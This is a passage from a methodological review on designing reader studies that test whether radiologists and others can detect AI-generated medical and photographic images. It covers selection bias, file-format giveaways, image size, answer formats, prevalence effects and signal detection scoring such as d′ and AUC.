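In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) deliberately made the test difficult. He took real photographs of men and women from a public collection, removed obvious celebrities and filtered the rest for quality. He then gave each photograph's caption to Midjourney, a commercial image generator, ran it several times and kept the most realistic results. The 165 users, who were not selected for any expertise, judged 20 images per session from a pool of 120. They were right 54% of the time. They labelled 52% of the generated images as fake, but also 44% of the real photographs. Pavão recruited largely through personal and professional networks, so he thought his users probably knew more about AI than most people and that the general public might do even worse.

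Accuracy on individual images ranged from 26% to 87%, so the average depends heavily on which images a test includes. The same is true of Cronshaw and Williams's study, for which AuntMinnie lists detection rates of 24% to 73% on the eight most convincing of the 20 fakes. If the study had used only those eight, the same radiologists would have caught about 59% of the fakes instead of 75%.

Pavão acknowledged the selection bias and called it acceptable, even desirable, because he wanted to test the hardest cases and because people usually post their best image rather than their first attempt. He is right for many kinds of forgery, because a forger can discard the failures, as Gu and colleagues pointed out about scientific figures.

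Hand-picking the fakes is misleading when nobody would pick them in practice, as when thousands of synthetic records end up in a research dataset. It also misleads when people quote the result as if it applied to AI images in general, which Pavão's title rather encourages. The result also depends on who does the picking, since a radiologist would choose a more convincing fake fracture than most claimants, who wouldn't know what to look for.

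The best solution is to test both a random set and a selected set, and report the results separately. Experimenters should also report how many images they generated, how many were discarded, and who chose which to keep. Even a random sample may depend on an earlier choice. Kim and colleagues drew their fakes at random, but a retina specialist had helped decide which version of the generator to use.

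### Matching the diagnosis and the patient

Real and fake items should have the same mix of diagnoses, ages, sexes, body parts and views. In the dental test, for instance, half of the real X-rays and half of the fakes showed an unusual C-shaped root canal. If all the fakes showed healthy lungs and half of the real X-rays showed pneumonia, readers could score well by calling diseased lungs real, without noticing anything artificial. This could happen in practice because generators are often trained mainly on images of healthy patients. EMJ's *AI Images Challenge Radiology Detection Skills* reports that nearly all the images used to tune Cronshaw and Williams's generator showed normal anatomy.

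Even with matching, the choice of diagnoses matters because some are harder to fake. Wang and colleagues used equal numbers of four conditions, and their radiologists detected 55% of the fakes showing a collapsed lung but only 39% of those showing pneumonia. A test with only collapsed lungs would have made the radiologists look considerably better. Kim and colleagues list using only normal retinas as a limitation.

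One way to match the content is to have the generator work from a written description of each real item, as Pavão did and as Wang and colleagues did. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) recommends evaluating detection software on fakes made this way. But Pavão noted that when two pictures are very similar, someone who sees both may guess that one is real and the other fake. In a test that shows items one at a time, the experimenter can prevent this by giving the two to different readers.

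### Several generators, and whole or edited fakes

Different generators leave different flaws. In *Evaluation of Perceptual Realism and Clinical Plausibility of AI-Generated Colon Polyp Images*, clinicians recognized nearly all the images from CycleGAN, an older type of generator, as AI-generated, but mistook more than three-quarters of those from newer diffusion models for real or slightly altered real images. An average over both would depend mostly on how many images of each type the researchers had included. Lee and colleagues found that images from Gemini and a version of Stable Diffusion tuned on radiology images were far more realistic than those from DALL-E 3 and Midjourney. A test should therefore use several generators, including those a forger would likely choose, and report a detection rate for each.

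The method of generation can matter as much as the model. Wang and colleagues' radiologists detected 56% of the fakes made from a written prompt alone, but 34% of those made from a prompt and a real X-ray. The real X-ray supplied a believable chest, so the model had to generate only the disease. Across combinations of model and method, the detection rate ranged from 30% to 64%.

These fakes were still new images, even when they closely followed a real one. In an edited scan, like those in the CT-GAN experiment, the reader has to find one small altered area. Whole and edited fakes need separate scores, since a reader who notices implausible ribs may be unable to notice a missing nodule. If the editing program slightly blurs or recompresses everything it saves, the experimenter should also pass the real scans through it without changing their content, so that the real and fake scans differ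 only in the edit.

### Giveaways that have nothing to do with realism

Readers may be able to separate the two groups because of how the experimenter prepared the files. The table lists common causes.

| Giveaway | How it can arise | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| File format and compression | Real items are JPEGs, fakes are PNGs | Start from uncompressed files or compress both groups equally |
| Cropping and shape | The generator makes only square images | Crop both groups to the same shape |
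| Resolution | Fakes are smaller, or somebody has enlarged them | Use the same native size where possible |
| Burned-in labels | Real scans carry side markers or hospital text and fakes don't, or the reverse | Remove labels from both groups or add the same ones |
| Metadata | File names, dates or scanner details differ | Rename the files and hide or standardize the details |
| Familiar real items | Readers know a teaching case, a public image or one of their own patients | Use unpublished items from elsewhere and ask readers what they recognized |

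Some of these differences may be legitimate evidence in some scenarios. An expert witness would look at the metadata, and a garbled side marker on a fake X-ray is a real generation error. A difference is a problem when it comes from the experiment and would be absent from an actual forgery.

*Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) shows how easily this happens with detection software. It examined GenImage, a large public collection of real and AI-made images. The real images were JPEGs of many sizes, while the fakes were uncompressed PNGs in four fixed sizes. The researchers trained a standard image classifier on part of the collection and tested it on real, uncompressed photographs of faces. It correctly called 80% of them real. Saving the same photographs as lightly compressed JPEGs raised the figure to 95%, and heavy compression raised it to 100%, so the classifier had partly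 learned to recognize JPEGs. Training on data without the format and size differences improved its accuracy on fakes from unfamiliar generators by more than 11 percentage points.

Two years later, *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) still had to correct for the format difference in GenImage. Before the correction, one detector appeared to improve when the researchers compressed the images heavily. The correction changed that trend but not the ranking of the detectors.

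Wang and colleagues used high-quality JPGs for the real X-rays and PNGs for the fakes. It's unclear how much this matters, because people probably can't see light JPEG compression. Anyone can see, though, that some images are square and others aren't.

### A test that changed with the size of the images

In *Overcoming barriers to data sharing with medical image generation*, DuMont Schütte, Hetzel and colleagues (2021) wanted to know whether hospitals could share synthetic scans instead of patients' scans. They trained generative adversarial networks on chest X-rays and on single slices of brain CT scans, then asked radiologists to sort sets of 50 real and 50 randomly sampled synthetic images at different sizes.

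| Images | Size in pixels | Radiologists | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 128 × 128 | 11 | No better than guessing |
| Brain CT slices | 128 × 128 | 9 | No better than guessing |
| Brain CT slices | 256 × 256 | 5 | 53% |
| Chest X-rays | 512 × 512 | 5 | 71% |

Radiologists' failure to tell synthetic scans from real ones in the first two rows is weak evidence of what they would notice at work, because the images were so small. A chest X-ray 128 pixels wide is a thumbnail, and the researchers said that even 512 pixels may be too few for an accurate diagnosis. Reporting only those two rows would make it seem that radiologists can't detect synthetic scans.

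The 71% also needs careful interpretation. At 512 pixels, the generator drew the chest fairly well but drew pacemakers, defibrillators and tubes badly, and these flaws were not yet visible at 128 pixels. The researchers suggested that the flaws helped the radiologists. If so, the result depended partly on how many of the sampled patients had such devices, and a forger could avoid the flaws by choosing a patient without one.

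It is also unclear whether the larger images revealed flaws that the smaller ones had hidden or whether the generator produced worse images at that size. The researchers trained it separately for each size, and training was less stable for the larger X-rays. They could have separated the two explanations by shrinking the 512-pixel fakes to 128 pixels and testing them again. With only five readers and a standard deviation of 15 points in their scores, the average for similar radiologists could plausibly be from the low 50s to the high 80s. The researchers did not test the larger-image results for statistical significance.

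The brain slices were close to full size, so 53% is stronger evidence of realism. But radiologists normally scroll through a whole scan and adjust the contrast, and here they saw only one slice at a fixed contrast. With a whole scan, they might have spotted fakes because neighboring slices didn't fit together.

Other experimenters vary the size on purpose. *A large-scale internal validation study of unsupervised virtual trichrome staining technologies* tested images of liver tissue that software had stained. It gave pathologists 200 images at each of three sizes because larger images were more likely to contain a visible flaw. A forgery test should include the size that readers see at work.

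### Checks before the real test

A pilot with a few readers who won't take part in the main test can reveal obvious problems. The experimenter should ask them to explain each answer. If someone says that the fakes all have a thin black border, the border is easy to remove. But readers can't always name what they noticed. Participants in *Human vs. AI* often gave "general impression" as their main reason, so a pilot with no complaints doesn't prove that the items are free of giveaways.

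Every item should then go through the same processing steps in the same order. Saving a JPEG as a PNG isn't enough, because the marks of compression stay in the picture. The *Bias-Free Training Paradigm* paper used one dataset in which both real and generated images were in raw format, and another in which researchers had compressed the fakes to about the same quality as the real images. For medical scans, uncompressed originals are preferable. Heavily compressing both groups would treat them equally, but it could also remove flaws that readers would normally see.

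A simple classifier provides a further check. The experimenter trains it to separate real items from fakes using only features that should have no connection with realism, such as file size, image dimensions, average brightness and the pixels along the border, and then tests it on new items. If it does clearly better than guessing, the real and fake items were prepared differently. A powerful classifier with access to the whole image is less useful, because it may detect traces of the generator that no human could see. The simple classifier can't show that readers used a particular clue, but fixing the difference usually takes much less work than repeating the study.

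### Why results age

A test of human readers takes months to run and publish, and generators improve in the meantime. Cronshaw and Williams's study appeared in July 2026, but its fakes came from Stable Diffusion 2.1, a 2022 model that they tuned on 20 to 30 reference images for each type of scan. Their 75% fairly describes how radiologists did against that model, but a forger in 2026 could use a much better one.

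A commercial model's name doesn't identify exactly what the test used, because companies update their models frequently, often without explaining what has changed. Wang and colleagues warn against assuming that performance stays the same as long as the name does. The experimenter should fix the version and settings before generating any items for the main test, since changing the model halfway through would mix two sets of fakes. The experimenter should also record the version and settings, along with the dates, full prompts, reference images and any later processing.

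It is just as important to keep the images, since a company may withdraw the model that made them. A later study could then show its readers both old and new fakes. If they still catch the old fakes but miss the new ones, the generators have improved. If they do better on the old fakes than the original readers did, people may have learned what to look for, or may have seen those images before. The fakes that Tordjman's team published for teaching come with quizzes, so they are less suitable for testing anyone who has taken the quizzes. Keeping some images private would avoid this problem.

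## Choosing the task and what readers are told

After choosing the readers and items, an experimenter has to decide what to ask about each item and how much to tell the readers beforehand.

### Three ways to answer

Readers can label each item as real or AI-generated, rate how strongly they suspect it is AI-generated, or choose between two items. *Objective task-based evaluation of artificial intelligence-based medical imaging methods* (2021) lists ratings and forced choice as the standard methods for studies of detection.

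| Format | What it measures | What it costs | Closest real situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no: is this item fake? | Sensitivity and false-alarm rate at the reader's own criterion | Little time, but skill and caution stay mixed together | An editor queries a figure or lets it through |
| Rating: how suspicious is it? | The ROC curve | Slightly more time per item, and instructions on using the scale | A fraud team decides which claims to check first |
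| Forced choice: which of these two is fake? | Skill without the criterion | Two items for every answer, and no false-alarm rate | Somebody has two versions of a file and knows that one is a forgery |

In *Generative adversarial network for glioblastoma ensures morphologic variations*, which used the yes-or-no format, two readers classified brain scans as real or synthetic with 55% and 62% accuracy. The first reader mistook 22 real images for synthetic ones and 23 synthetic images for real ones. The second made 20 and 18 of these errors, respectively, so neither reader seems to have heavily favored one answer.

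An experimenter can ask readers for both a yes-or-no decision and a score. In his talk *Tutorial on Reader Study Designs and MRMC Analysis*, Gallas (2022), a scientist at the US Food and Drug Administration, recommends asking for the decision before the score. Clinicians don't normally score images this way, so he advises giving them written instructions that explain what the scores mean. He also recommends telling them in the instructions that the study isn't evaluating them and that their scores need only rank the items, since asking for true probabilities brings "too much baggage".

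Forced choice removes the criterion because every reader, however cautious, has to pick one item from each pair. Unsure readers may favor one side of the screen, so the experimenter should place the fake on the left or right at random.

The drawback of a paired test is that readers can compare the fake with a genuine image and know that exactly one of them is fake. A claims handler who gets a single X-ray has neither advantage. In a pair, a reader can choose an image because it is slightly smoother than the other, even if neither would have looked odd alone. The comparison was especially close in *Generation of Heterogeneous PET Images from Uniform Organ Activity Maps* (2026). Its four image analysts saw each synthetic PET scan (an image of where a radioactive tracer has collected in the body) next to the original the generator was trying to match, which a forger would not supply.

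### Six levels of confidence about mammograms

*High-resolution synthesis of high-density breast mammograms* (Garrucho, Kushibar and colleagues, 2023) used ratings to test generators that made breasts look denser. Dense tissue can hide tumors, and the researchers wanted more examples of dense breasts for training cancer-detection software. They trained the generators on images from Britain (OPTIMAM), Sweden (CSAW) and Portugal (BCDR), and made the fakes by altering real British mammograms.

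Two breast radiologists and a surgical oncologist judged 90 real and 90 synthetic mammograms, one at a time. A panel next to each image offered six choices, from confident it was real to confident it was fake. The researchers assigned the choices evenly spaced values from 0.05 to 0.95 and drew an ROC curve for each reader, generator and view. The table shows the average AUC of the three readers.

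| Generator's training images | View from above | Angled side view |
|---|---|---|
| OPTIMAM | 0.615 | 0.743 |
| CSAW | 0.675 | 0.704 |
| BCDR | 0.824 | 0.954 |

Results varied widely between image collections and between readers, which a single accuracy figure would have hidden. The Portuguese collection contained old digitized films from a different make of scanner, and the researchers thought this mismatch had made its generator's images easy to recognize. On the CSAW images taken from above, one radiologist had an AUC of 0.887 and the surgeon had 0.489, about the same as guessing. The 180 images were spread evenly over six combinations, so each of these figures is based on only about 30 images, and some of the variation is probably chance.

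Garrucho and colleagues also shrank every image from more than 3,000 pixels in height to at most 532. They wanted to know whether the anatomy was believable, so they hid a checkerboard pattern and a lack of sharpness that would have revealed the fakes. Shrinking the images suits that question, but a test of forgery should show them to readers at full size.

### Paired scans and an ideal observer

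Abhinav Jha's group at Washington University in St. Louis has developed the paired test for synthetic PET scans. *Observer-study-based approaches to quantitatively evaluate the realism of synthetic medical images* (Liu, Wolfe and colleagues, 2023) describes free web software for running it. The reader sees a real and a synthetic image side by side, picks the one they think is real and gives a confidence level. They can adjust the contrast or invert the image, as on clinical equipment, and leave comments.

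Five PET physicians and a PET physicist, with 7 to 40 years of experience, each judged 50 pairs of lung cancer images. The fakes came from a simulation based on physics and chance variation, so the study tested the method on synthetic images not made by generative AI. The readers' scores ranged from 44% to 58%. They add up to 156 correct answers out of 300 (52%), although the paper's text gives 164 (55%).

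The paper concludes that the readers had limited ability to tell the images apart, and notes that they were confident in only 43% of their right answers and 25% of their wrong ones. By the same counts, readers were right 71 times out of 105 (68%) when they were confident and 93 times out of 195 (48%) when they were not. Some pairs may therefore have contained a clue that at least some readers recognized. The discrepancy in the totals makes this uncertain, but the difference in accuracy shows why a confidence question is worth adding to a forced-choice test.

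A score of 50% means that a reader couldn't separate these images, but the real and synthetic images may still differ statistically. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a computer program that reduces each image to one number and calls the image with the higher number real. If the number were average brightness, and the real and synthetic images were equally bright on average and varied equally in brightness, the program would score 50% however much the images differed in other ways. Human readers use more than one feature, but not everything in the image.

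The group's companion method replaces the human with an "ideal observer", a theoretical decision-maker that uses all the statistical information in an image. For any image, it compares how probable that image would be among real scans with how probable it would be among synthetic ones, and decides by the ratio of the two. No other observer can do better on average. Liu and colleagues showed that its AUC depends on how much the two groups of images overlap:

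AUC ≈ ½ + ½ erf(√(2D)), where D = −ln B

B measures the overlap between the real and synthetic scans. To calculate it, one multiplies each possible image's probability among real scans by its probability among synthetic scans, takes the square root, and adds the results for all possible images. B is 1 if the two groups are distributed identically and 0 if they have no image in common. D is the Bhattacharyya distance, which measures how far apart two distributions are, and erf is a standard function that rises from 0 towards 1. The formula is approximate because its derivation drops the smaller terms of a series.

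The ideal observer's AUC would be about 0.74 with B at 0.9, and still about 0.58 with B at 0.99. It falls to 0.5 only when the distributions match exactly. An ideal observer could therefore support the claim that there is nothing left to detect, which no human test can support.

Nobody can yet run this test on clinical scans, because it requires knowing the probability of every possible image. Liu and colleagues presented it only as theory and warned against using the formula to interpret human scores. The group's earlier paper, *Observer study-based evaluation of a stochastic and physics-based method* (2021), describes experienced human readers as the practical alternative. Humans are also the right observers for a question about forgery, because a difference that only an ideal observer could detect would not help a radiologist.

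### Reading first without a warning

All these formats require telling readers that some items are fake. To find out whether readers would notice fakes unprompted, the experimenter needs to start with a different task. In a two-phase study, readers first do an ordinary diagnostic reading with no mention of fakes. They then answer a neutral question, are warned that some items are fake, and do another reading in one of the formats above. The unwarned reading has to come first because readers can't forget a warning.

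The CT-GAN experiment and Tordjman's study both followed this plan. In Tordjman's study, 7 of 17 radiologists noticed AI-made images before the warning. In the first phase, the experimenter compares the readers' diagnoses with what the real and altered scans should show, and checks their reports for spontaneous remarks about odd images. The experimenter must decide beforehand what counts as noticing, because a reader who writes "Poor image quality, suggest repeating" might well stop a forgery from doing harm without suspecting one.

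Between the phases, the experimenter can first ask "Did you notice anything unusual about any of these images?", which lets readers mention forgery without suggesting it. The experimenter can then ask "Did any of them look AI-generated?", provided that readers can't go back and change their first answer. This second question is a warning, and readers may say yes because it makes AI-generated images seem likely. Readers should also say which images they mean, since a reader who finds the set strange may have noticed an unusual real scan.

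The warned phase should use new items, because readers may otherwise remember their diagnoses or an image that had bothered them. If the two sets differ in difficulty, the difference could look like an effect of the warning, so half the readers should see set A first and the other half set B. Practice and tiredness could also affect the second phase. A separate group that gets the warning from the start would help show how large these effects are.

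Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, provide a good model for the unwarned phase, although they studied missed cancers and used only real mammograms. Over nine months they slipped 100 test cases into the normal work of a hospital's breast-screening service. They gave the cases fictitious names, dates of birth and identification numbers, and blocked any official interpretation of them. A radiologist who tried to file a final abnormal report learned only then that the case was a test. None of the 14 radiologists reported recognizing an inserted case before that.

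All 14 had given written consent to take part. Readers in a forgery test can likewise agree in advance to judge some test cases whose full purpose will be explained at the end. An ethics committee should approve the concealment, and the consent form can omit details but should not contain false statements. Fakes must stay out of real patients' records. In a working hospital, someone must also be able to stop an inserted case before a colleague orders a biopsy or tries to phone the fictitious patient.

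The experimenter should debrief readers soon after the last one finishes, because readers debriefed earlier could warn colleagues who have yet to take part. The experimenter should explain which items were fake and why the study concealed this, answer questions and let readers withdraw their answers. Employers should not receive individual scores, because a manager might fault a radiologist for not recognizing a fracture as fake, even though the job doesn't normally require this.

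### What the share of fakes does to readers

Fakes are probably rare in most hospitals but common in most tests. This difference matters because prevalence can change how people behave, and so alter sensitivity and specificity. In laboratory searches, volunteers missed 7% of targets when targets appeared half the time and 30% when they appeared 1% of the time. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. False alarms usually fall as misses rise, and *How one block of trials influences the next*, a study of skin-lesion images, describes the effect as largely, but not entirely, a shift in criterion (how much evidence people need before they report a target).

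Evans and colleagues found a similar pattern among experts. They spread 100 test cases, half of which showed cancer, so thinly among a clinic's mammograms that the prevalence of cancer there stayed at about 1%. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 cases in a laboratory, where the prevalence was 50%.

| Setting | Prevalence of cancer | Cancers missed | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | About 1% | 30% | 20% |
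| Laboratory | 50% | 12% | 27% |

All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic. The difference in false positives was not statistically significant. Under the usual bell-curve model of ratings, greater caution alone would have cut false positives to about 10%, so something besides the criterion may have changed. Also, only one radiologist read each case in the clinic, and the laboratory readers knew they were in a study. Evans and colleagues acknowledged this but thought motivation, if anything, would have been higher in the clinic.

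David Gur's group found a much smaller effect of prevalence among radiologists in the laboratory. Boone, Halligan and colleagues (2011), in *Systematic review*, summarize its 2003 experiment, in which 14 readers judged chest images with abnormalities in 2% to 28% of cases. Prevalence had no significant effect on accuracy, but a reanalysis found that readers were more confident an abnormality was present when prevalence was 2% than when it was 28%. Evans and colleagues regard this as consistent with a change of criterion. If so, rarity seems to have made readers more willing to report an abnormality, the opposite of the classic effect.

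The two sets of findings are partly compatible, because readers can miss fewer cases and raise more false alarms while the AUC stays the same. The studies also covered different ranges, and Gur's group never tested a prevalence near 50%. In an older study of blood clots in the lungs, which Boone and colleagues also review, six readers' sensitivity rose from 60% to 75% when prevalence rose from 20% to 60%, but the study had only 24 cases.

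The direction of the prevalence effect isn't settled. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* cites experiments in which people became more willing to call something a target as targets became rarer. When people don't know the prevalence in advance, the direction may depend on whether they are told after each answer if it was right.

Readers' expectations can affect how they examine images, regardless of what the images show. In *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search*, Reed, Ryan and colleagues (2011) told 22 radiologists to expect different numbers of abnormal chest X-rays. The ROC results did not change significantly, but the radiologists' eyes moved around more when they expected more abnormalities. *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability* calculates from this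 and a similar experiment that readers' average time on a normal film rose from 8–10 seconds when they expected 30% of films to be abnormal to 17–18 seconds when they expected 73%. Half of the films were abnormal throughout.

Reading in a laboratory also affects performance. In *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), also by Gur's group, nine radiologists performed better in the clinic than when they read the same mammograms in a laboratory, and differed less from each other. This is hard to reconcile with the extra misses that Evans and colleagues found in the clinic. Missing information may be part of the explanation. Boone and colleagues describe a study of ultrasound images in which two specialists did worse in the research setting, but the gap was smaller when they had the patients' earlier results. The evidence is limited. From 11,247 abstracts, the reviewers found only 12 relevant studies,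 three of them on prevalence and none on the effect of hiding the prevalence from readers.

In a real-or-fake test, the AUC from a set with many fakes may carry over to practice better than the sensitivity does. A test that is half fakes gives a good estimate of skill from a manageable number of items. A second group of readers can then judge a set with few fakes, to show how much sensitivity and the false-alarm rate change. The two groups should not share readers, because the prevalence of fakes and the feedback in one block of images can affect decisions in the next.

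The experimenter should tell every reader the same thing about the number of fakes. If the experimenter gives no number, readers will guess, and their guesses will affect how readily they call an item fake. If the experimenter announces that exactly half are fake, readers may keep count and even up their answers towards the end. The experimenter can reasonably say that the set may contain any number of fakes, including none. *Clinical Evaluation of Medical Image Synthesis* (2024) included a block in which experts judged whether images from a capsule camera in the gut were real or synthetic, although all of them were real. Such a block measures how often experts call real images synthetic merely because they suspect fakes.

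### Running the session

Each reader should get the items in a different random order, so that the same items don't always come last, when readers are most tired. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* notes that researchers first saw detection decline over 30-minute sessions among radar operators in the Second World War, and that demanding tasks make the decline steeper. Short sessions with breaks reduce the problem.

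Unscored practice items prevent readers from learning the task during the test. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of abbreviated breast MRI (abMRI) interpretation training*, readers new to breast MRI improved during the reading task without being told the right answers, while experienced readers did not improve. The share of fakes in the practice set also matters. According to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, a burst of practice with many targets and full feedback helped people find rare targets afterwards. Such practice would be useful for airport screeners, but in a forgery test it could make readers more suspicious than they are at work.

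Adding extra targets during the task itself is riskier. When *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* added dummy targets to a simulated screening task, participants found more targets, but false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%.

Studies should withhold feedback during the scored part, because a reader who learns that one smooth-looking image was fake will look for smoothness in the rest. Garrucho and colleagues gave none for this reason. Feedback before scoring makes sense if the aim is to measure what trained readers can do. In *Observer study-based evaluation of TGAN architecture used to generate oncological PET images* (2023), eight readers first judged 40 pairs with feedback, to learn any differences between real and synthetic scans, and then 130 pairs that counted. If readers still can't tell the scans apart after such training, that is stronger evidence of realism than if they had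 not been trained.

Time limits should match readers' normal working conditions. A limit of a few seconds per scan would make fakes seem more convincing than they are, while unlimited time would overstate the accuracy of readers who usually have a long list to get through. The pace can also change how often readers flag something. Boone and colleagues report that when one mammography service switched to reading in large, fast batches, the share of women called back for more tests fell from 20.1% to 16.2%, with no significant change in cancers found. The software should record the time per item even if there is no limit.

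Readers also need their usual tools, mainly zoom and windowing, which changes the range of brightness visible on the screen. Without them, a flaw in the dark parts of a scan may not show, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that it wasn't there or that experts couldn't see it. Radiologists should see the images at full resolution on a calibrated diagnostic display, since a laptop can hide fine detail, but a claims handler who works on a laptop should be tested on one.

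No reader should judge the same item twice in one session, because they may repeat a remembered answer instead of making a new judgment. If a study needs a second reading, a gap of some weeks is a sensible precaution, although Boone and colleagues found no evidence that memory affects results. In one study they reviewed, seven of eight radiologists did not remember any of the mammograms they had read before. But a fake with a strange-looking rib may be easier to remember than an ordinary mammogram. Readers should be able to correct their latest answer in case they entered it by mistake, but not change earlier answers after later items have taught them what to look for.

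## Turning answers into a measure of detection

Percent correct, the obvious score for a real-or-fake test, depends on the reader's skill, the reader's criterion for calling something fake and the share of fakes in the test. We can't tell from the score alone how much each contributed.

In the chest X-ray test by Wang and colleagues, a sensitivity of 45.0% and a specificity of 92.4% gave an accuracy of only 54.5% because four-fifths of the images were fake. The same two rates would give an accuracy of 68.7% if half the images were fake, and 91.9% if 1% were. In that last case, someone who answered "real" every time without looking at the images would score 99%.

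The 68.7% is also the average of sensitivity and specificity, or "balanced accuracy", which Wang and colleagues report. Balanced accuracy doesn't depend on prevalence, but it still depends on the criterion. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) gives an example in which two people try to recognize faces they have seen before. One says "old" to 84% of the old faces and 16% of the new ones, and the other to 98% of the old faces and 50% of the new ones. According to the theory, both separate old faces from new ones equally well, and the second is just readier to say "old". But their balanced accuracies are 84% and 74%, which makes the first person's memory look better.

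### Separating skill from the criterion

Signal detection theory assumes that each item gives the reader an impression of how suspicious it is. Fakes look more suspicious than real items on average, but the two groups overlap. The reader answers "fake" whenever the impression is stronger than their criterion. Skill is the distance between the two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations:

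d′ = z(sensitivity) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve. It is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. In the chest X-ray test, 7.6% of the real films looked suspicious enough for the radiologists to call them synthetic, which puts the criterion 1.43 standard deviations above the average real film. They called 45.0% of the fakes synthetic, which puts the criterion 0.12 standard deviations above the average fake. The average fake therefore looked 1.31 standard deviations more suspicious than the average real film, and this difference is d′. A reader who can't tell the two groups apart has a d′ of 0.

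Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, also give a formula for the criterion:

c = −½ × [z(sensitivity) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The value c is the distance between the criterion and the neutral point halfway between the two averages. A positive c means that the reader is reluctant to say "fake". Here c is 0.78. If the radiologists had kept the same skill but used a neutral criterion, their sensitivity, specificity and percent correct would all have been about 74%, whatever the share of fakes. Their caution therefore lowered their accuracy in this test by about 20 percentage points.

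The same model gives the area under the ROC curve:

AUC = Φ(d′/√2)

Φ reverses z, turning a position on the normal curve into the proportion of the curve below it. The formula comes from imagining a forced-choice test in which the reader compares a fake with a real item and picks the more suspicious one. The fake's suspiciousness minus the real item's averages d′. Because both impressions vary, this difference varies more than either does alone, with a standard deviation of √2. The reader is right whenever the difference is above zero, which happens in a proportion Φ(d′/√2) of pairs. With a d′ of 1.31, the AUC is about 0.82, so under the model, these radiologists would pick the fake in about 82% of random pairs.

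Both d′ and this AUC formula assume that suspicion follows a normal curve in each group, with the same spread in each. If either assumption is wrong, d′ will change with the criterion even when skill stays the same. Stanislaw and Todorov consider equal spread the more doubtful assumption, and point out that it can't be tested with yes-or-no answers.

The formula for d′ also fails if a reader has a rate of exactly 0% or 100%, because z is then infinite. This happens easily when a cautious reader judges only a few dozen real items. Hautus's *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects* compared two remedies in computer simulations. One adds 0.5 to each of the four counts in the reader's table, and the other changes only the extreme rates. The first always underestimated the true d′, but it was less biased than the second. With the first remedy, a reader who caught 30 of 40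 fakes and had no false alarms on 60 real items would have a d′ of about 3.1.

### The chest X-ray study rescored

The radiologists judged 320 fakes of each of four kinds, for a total of 1,280 judgments per kind. The table uses the same false-alarm rate throughout, 97 out of 1,280 judgments of real films. The last column gives the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, a software measure of how much a set of images differs statistically from the real ones (lower means more similar).

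| Fakes | Called synthetic | d′ | AUC | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, written prompt only | 63.5% | 1.78 | 0.90 | 143.5 |
| GPT, written prompt only | 48.7% | 1.40 | 0.84 | 118.2 |
| Gemini, prompt and real X-ray | 37.8% | 1.12 | 0.79 | 104.8 |
| GPT, prompt and real X-ray | 30.2% | 0.91 | 0.74 | 53.4 |
| All fakes | 45.0% | 1.31 | 0.82 | – |

The radiologists missed 70% of the hardest fakes, but their AUC of 0.74 means that they should be able to pick out the fake from a random pair of one such fake and one real image about three times in four. A hospital whose radiologists are equally cautious about calling an image fake would miss most of these fakes. The AUC is the better measure for a researcher who wants to know whether the images contain visible clues.

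The criterion can't explain the differences between the four kinds of fake. The radiologists didn't know which model or method had produced an image, so they couldn't apply a stricter criterion to one kind than another. Ranking the four kinds by FID gives the same order as ranking them by how well the radiologists detected them. Wang and colleagues repeatedly split the real films into random halves and got an average FID of 43.4 between the halves, not far below the 53.4 for the fakes that were hardest to detect. The GPT model kept more of the real X-ray it started from than the Gemini model did, which may be why its fakes were harder to detect.

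The researchers also fitted a statistical model that allowed for differences between radiologists and between the original cases. Giving the generator a real X-ray cut the odds that a radiologist would call the fake synthetic by about three quarters (odds ratio 0.26). The odds were 2.26 times as high for Gemini's fakes as for GPT's, and 3.25 times as high for a collapsed lung as for an enlarged heart. Fakes of men were somewhat harder to detect than fakes of women (odds ratio 0.75), and age made no significant difference. The researchers suggest that the generators struggle to draw the fine line at the edge of a collapsed lung, but this is a guess because they did not record what the radiologists noticed.

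A smaller study shows that similar accuracy can occur without skill at detection. In *Generative adversarial networks-based Image-to-Image translation allows tumor consistency prediction*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a program to turn standard MRI scans of pituitary tumors into more specialized MRI images. Two neuroradiologists each judged 75 real and 75 synthetic images.

| | Correct | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | d′ |
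|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, four radiologists | 54.5% | 45.0% | 7.6% | 1.31 |
| Pituitary MRI, neuroradiologist 1 | 48.7% | 17.3% | 20.0% | −0.10 |
| Pituitary MRI, neuroradiologist 2 | 52.0% | 20.0% | 16.0% | 0.15 |

All of these readers were reluctant to say "fake", and their accuracy differs by only a few points. But the neuroradiologists, unlike the chest radiologists, called synthetic and real images fake about equally often. (The rates in the text of the pituitary paper differ from its table by one image for each reader, which barely affects d′.)

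### What pooling the readers hides

The chest X-ray figures above combine the answers of all four radiologists as if one person had given them. Stanislaw and Todorov say that researchers should do this only when people have similar skill and criteria. These radiologists' detection rates ranged widely, from 5% to 56%, on image-conditioned fakes, which were made from a prompt and a real X-ray. Their agreement was also low. Kappa, which is 0 when agreement is at the level expected by chance, was 0.31 for fakes made from a prompt alone and 0.13 for image-conditioned ones.

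The radiologist with four years of experience caught only 15 of the 320 image-conditioned GPT fakes, or 4.7%. If this reader also called 5% of the real films synthetic, the results would show no ability to detect these fakes. If the reader called only 1% of the real films synthetic, d′ would be about 0.65. We can't determine from the pooled false-alarm rate of 7.6% which figure is closer to this reader's actual rate.

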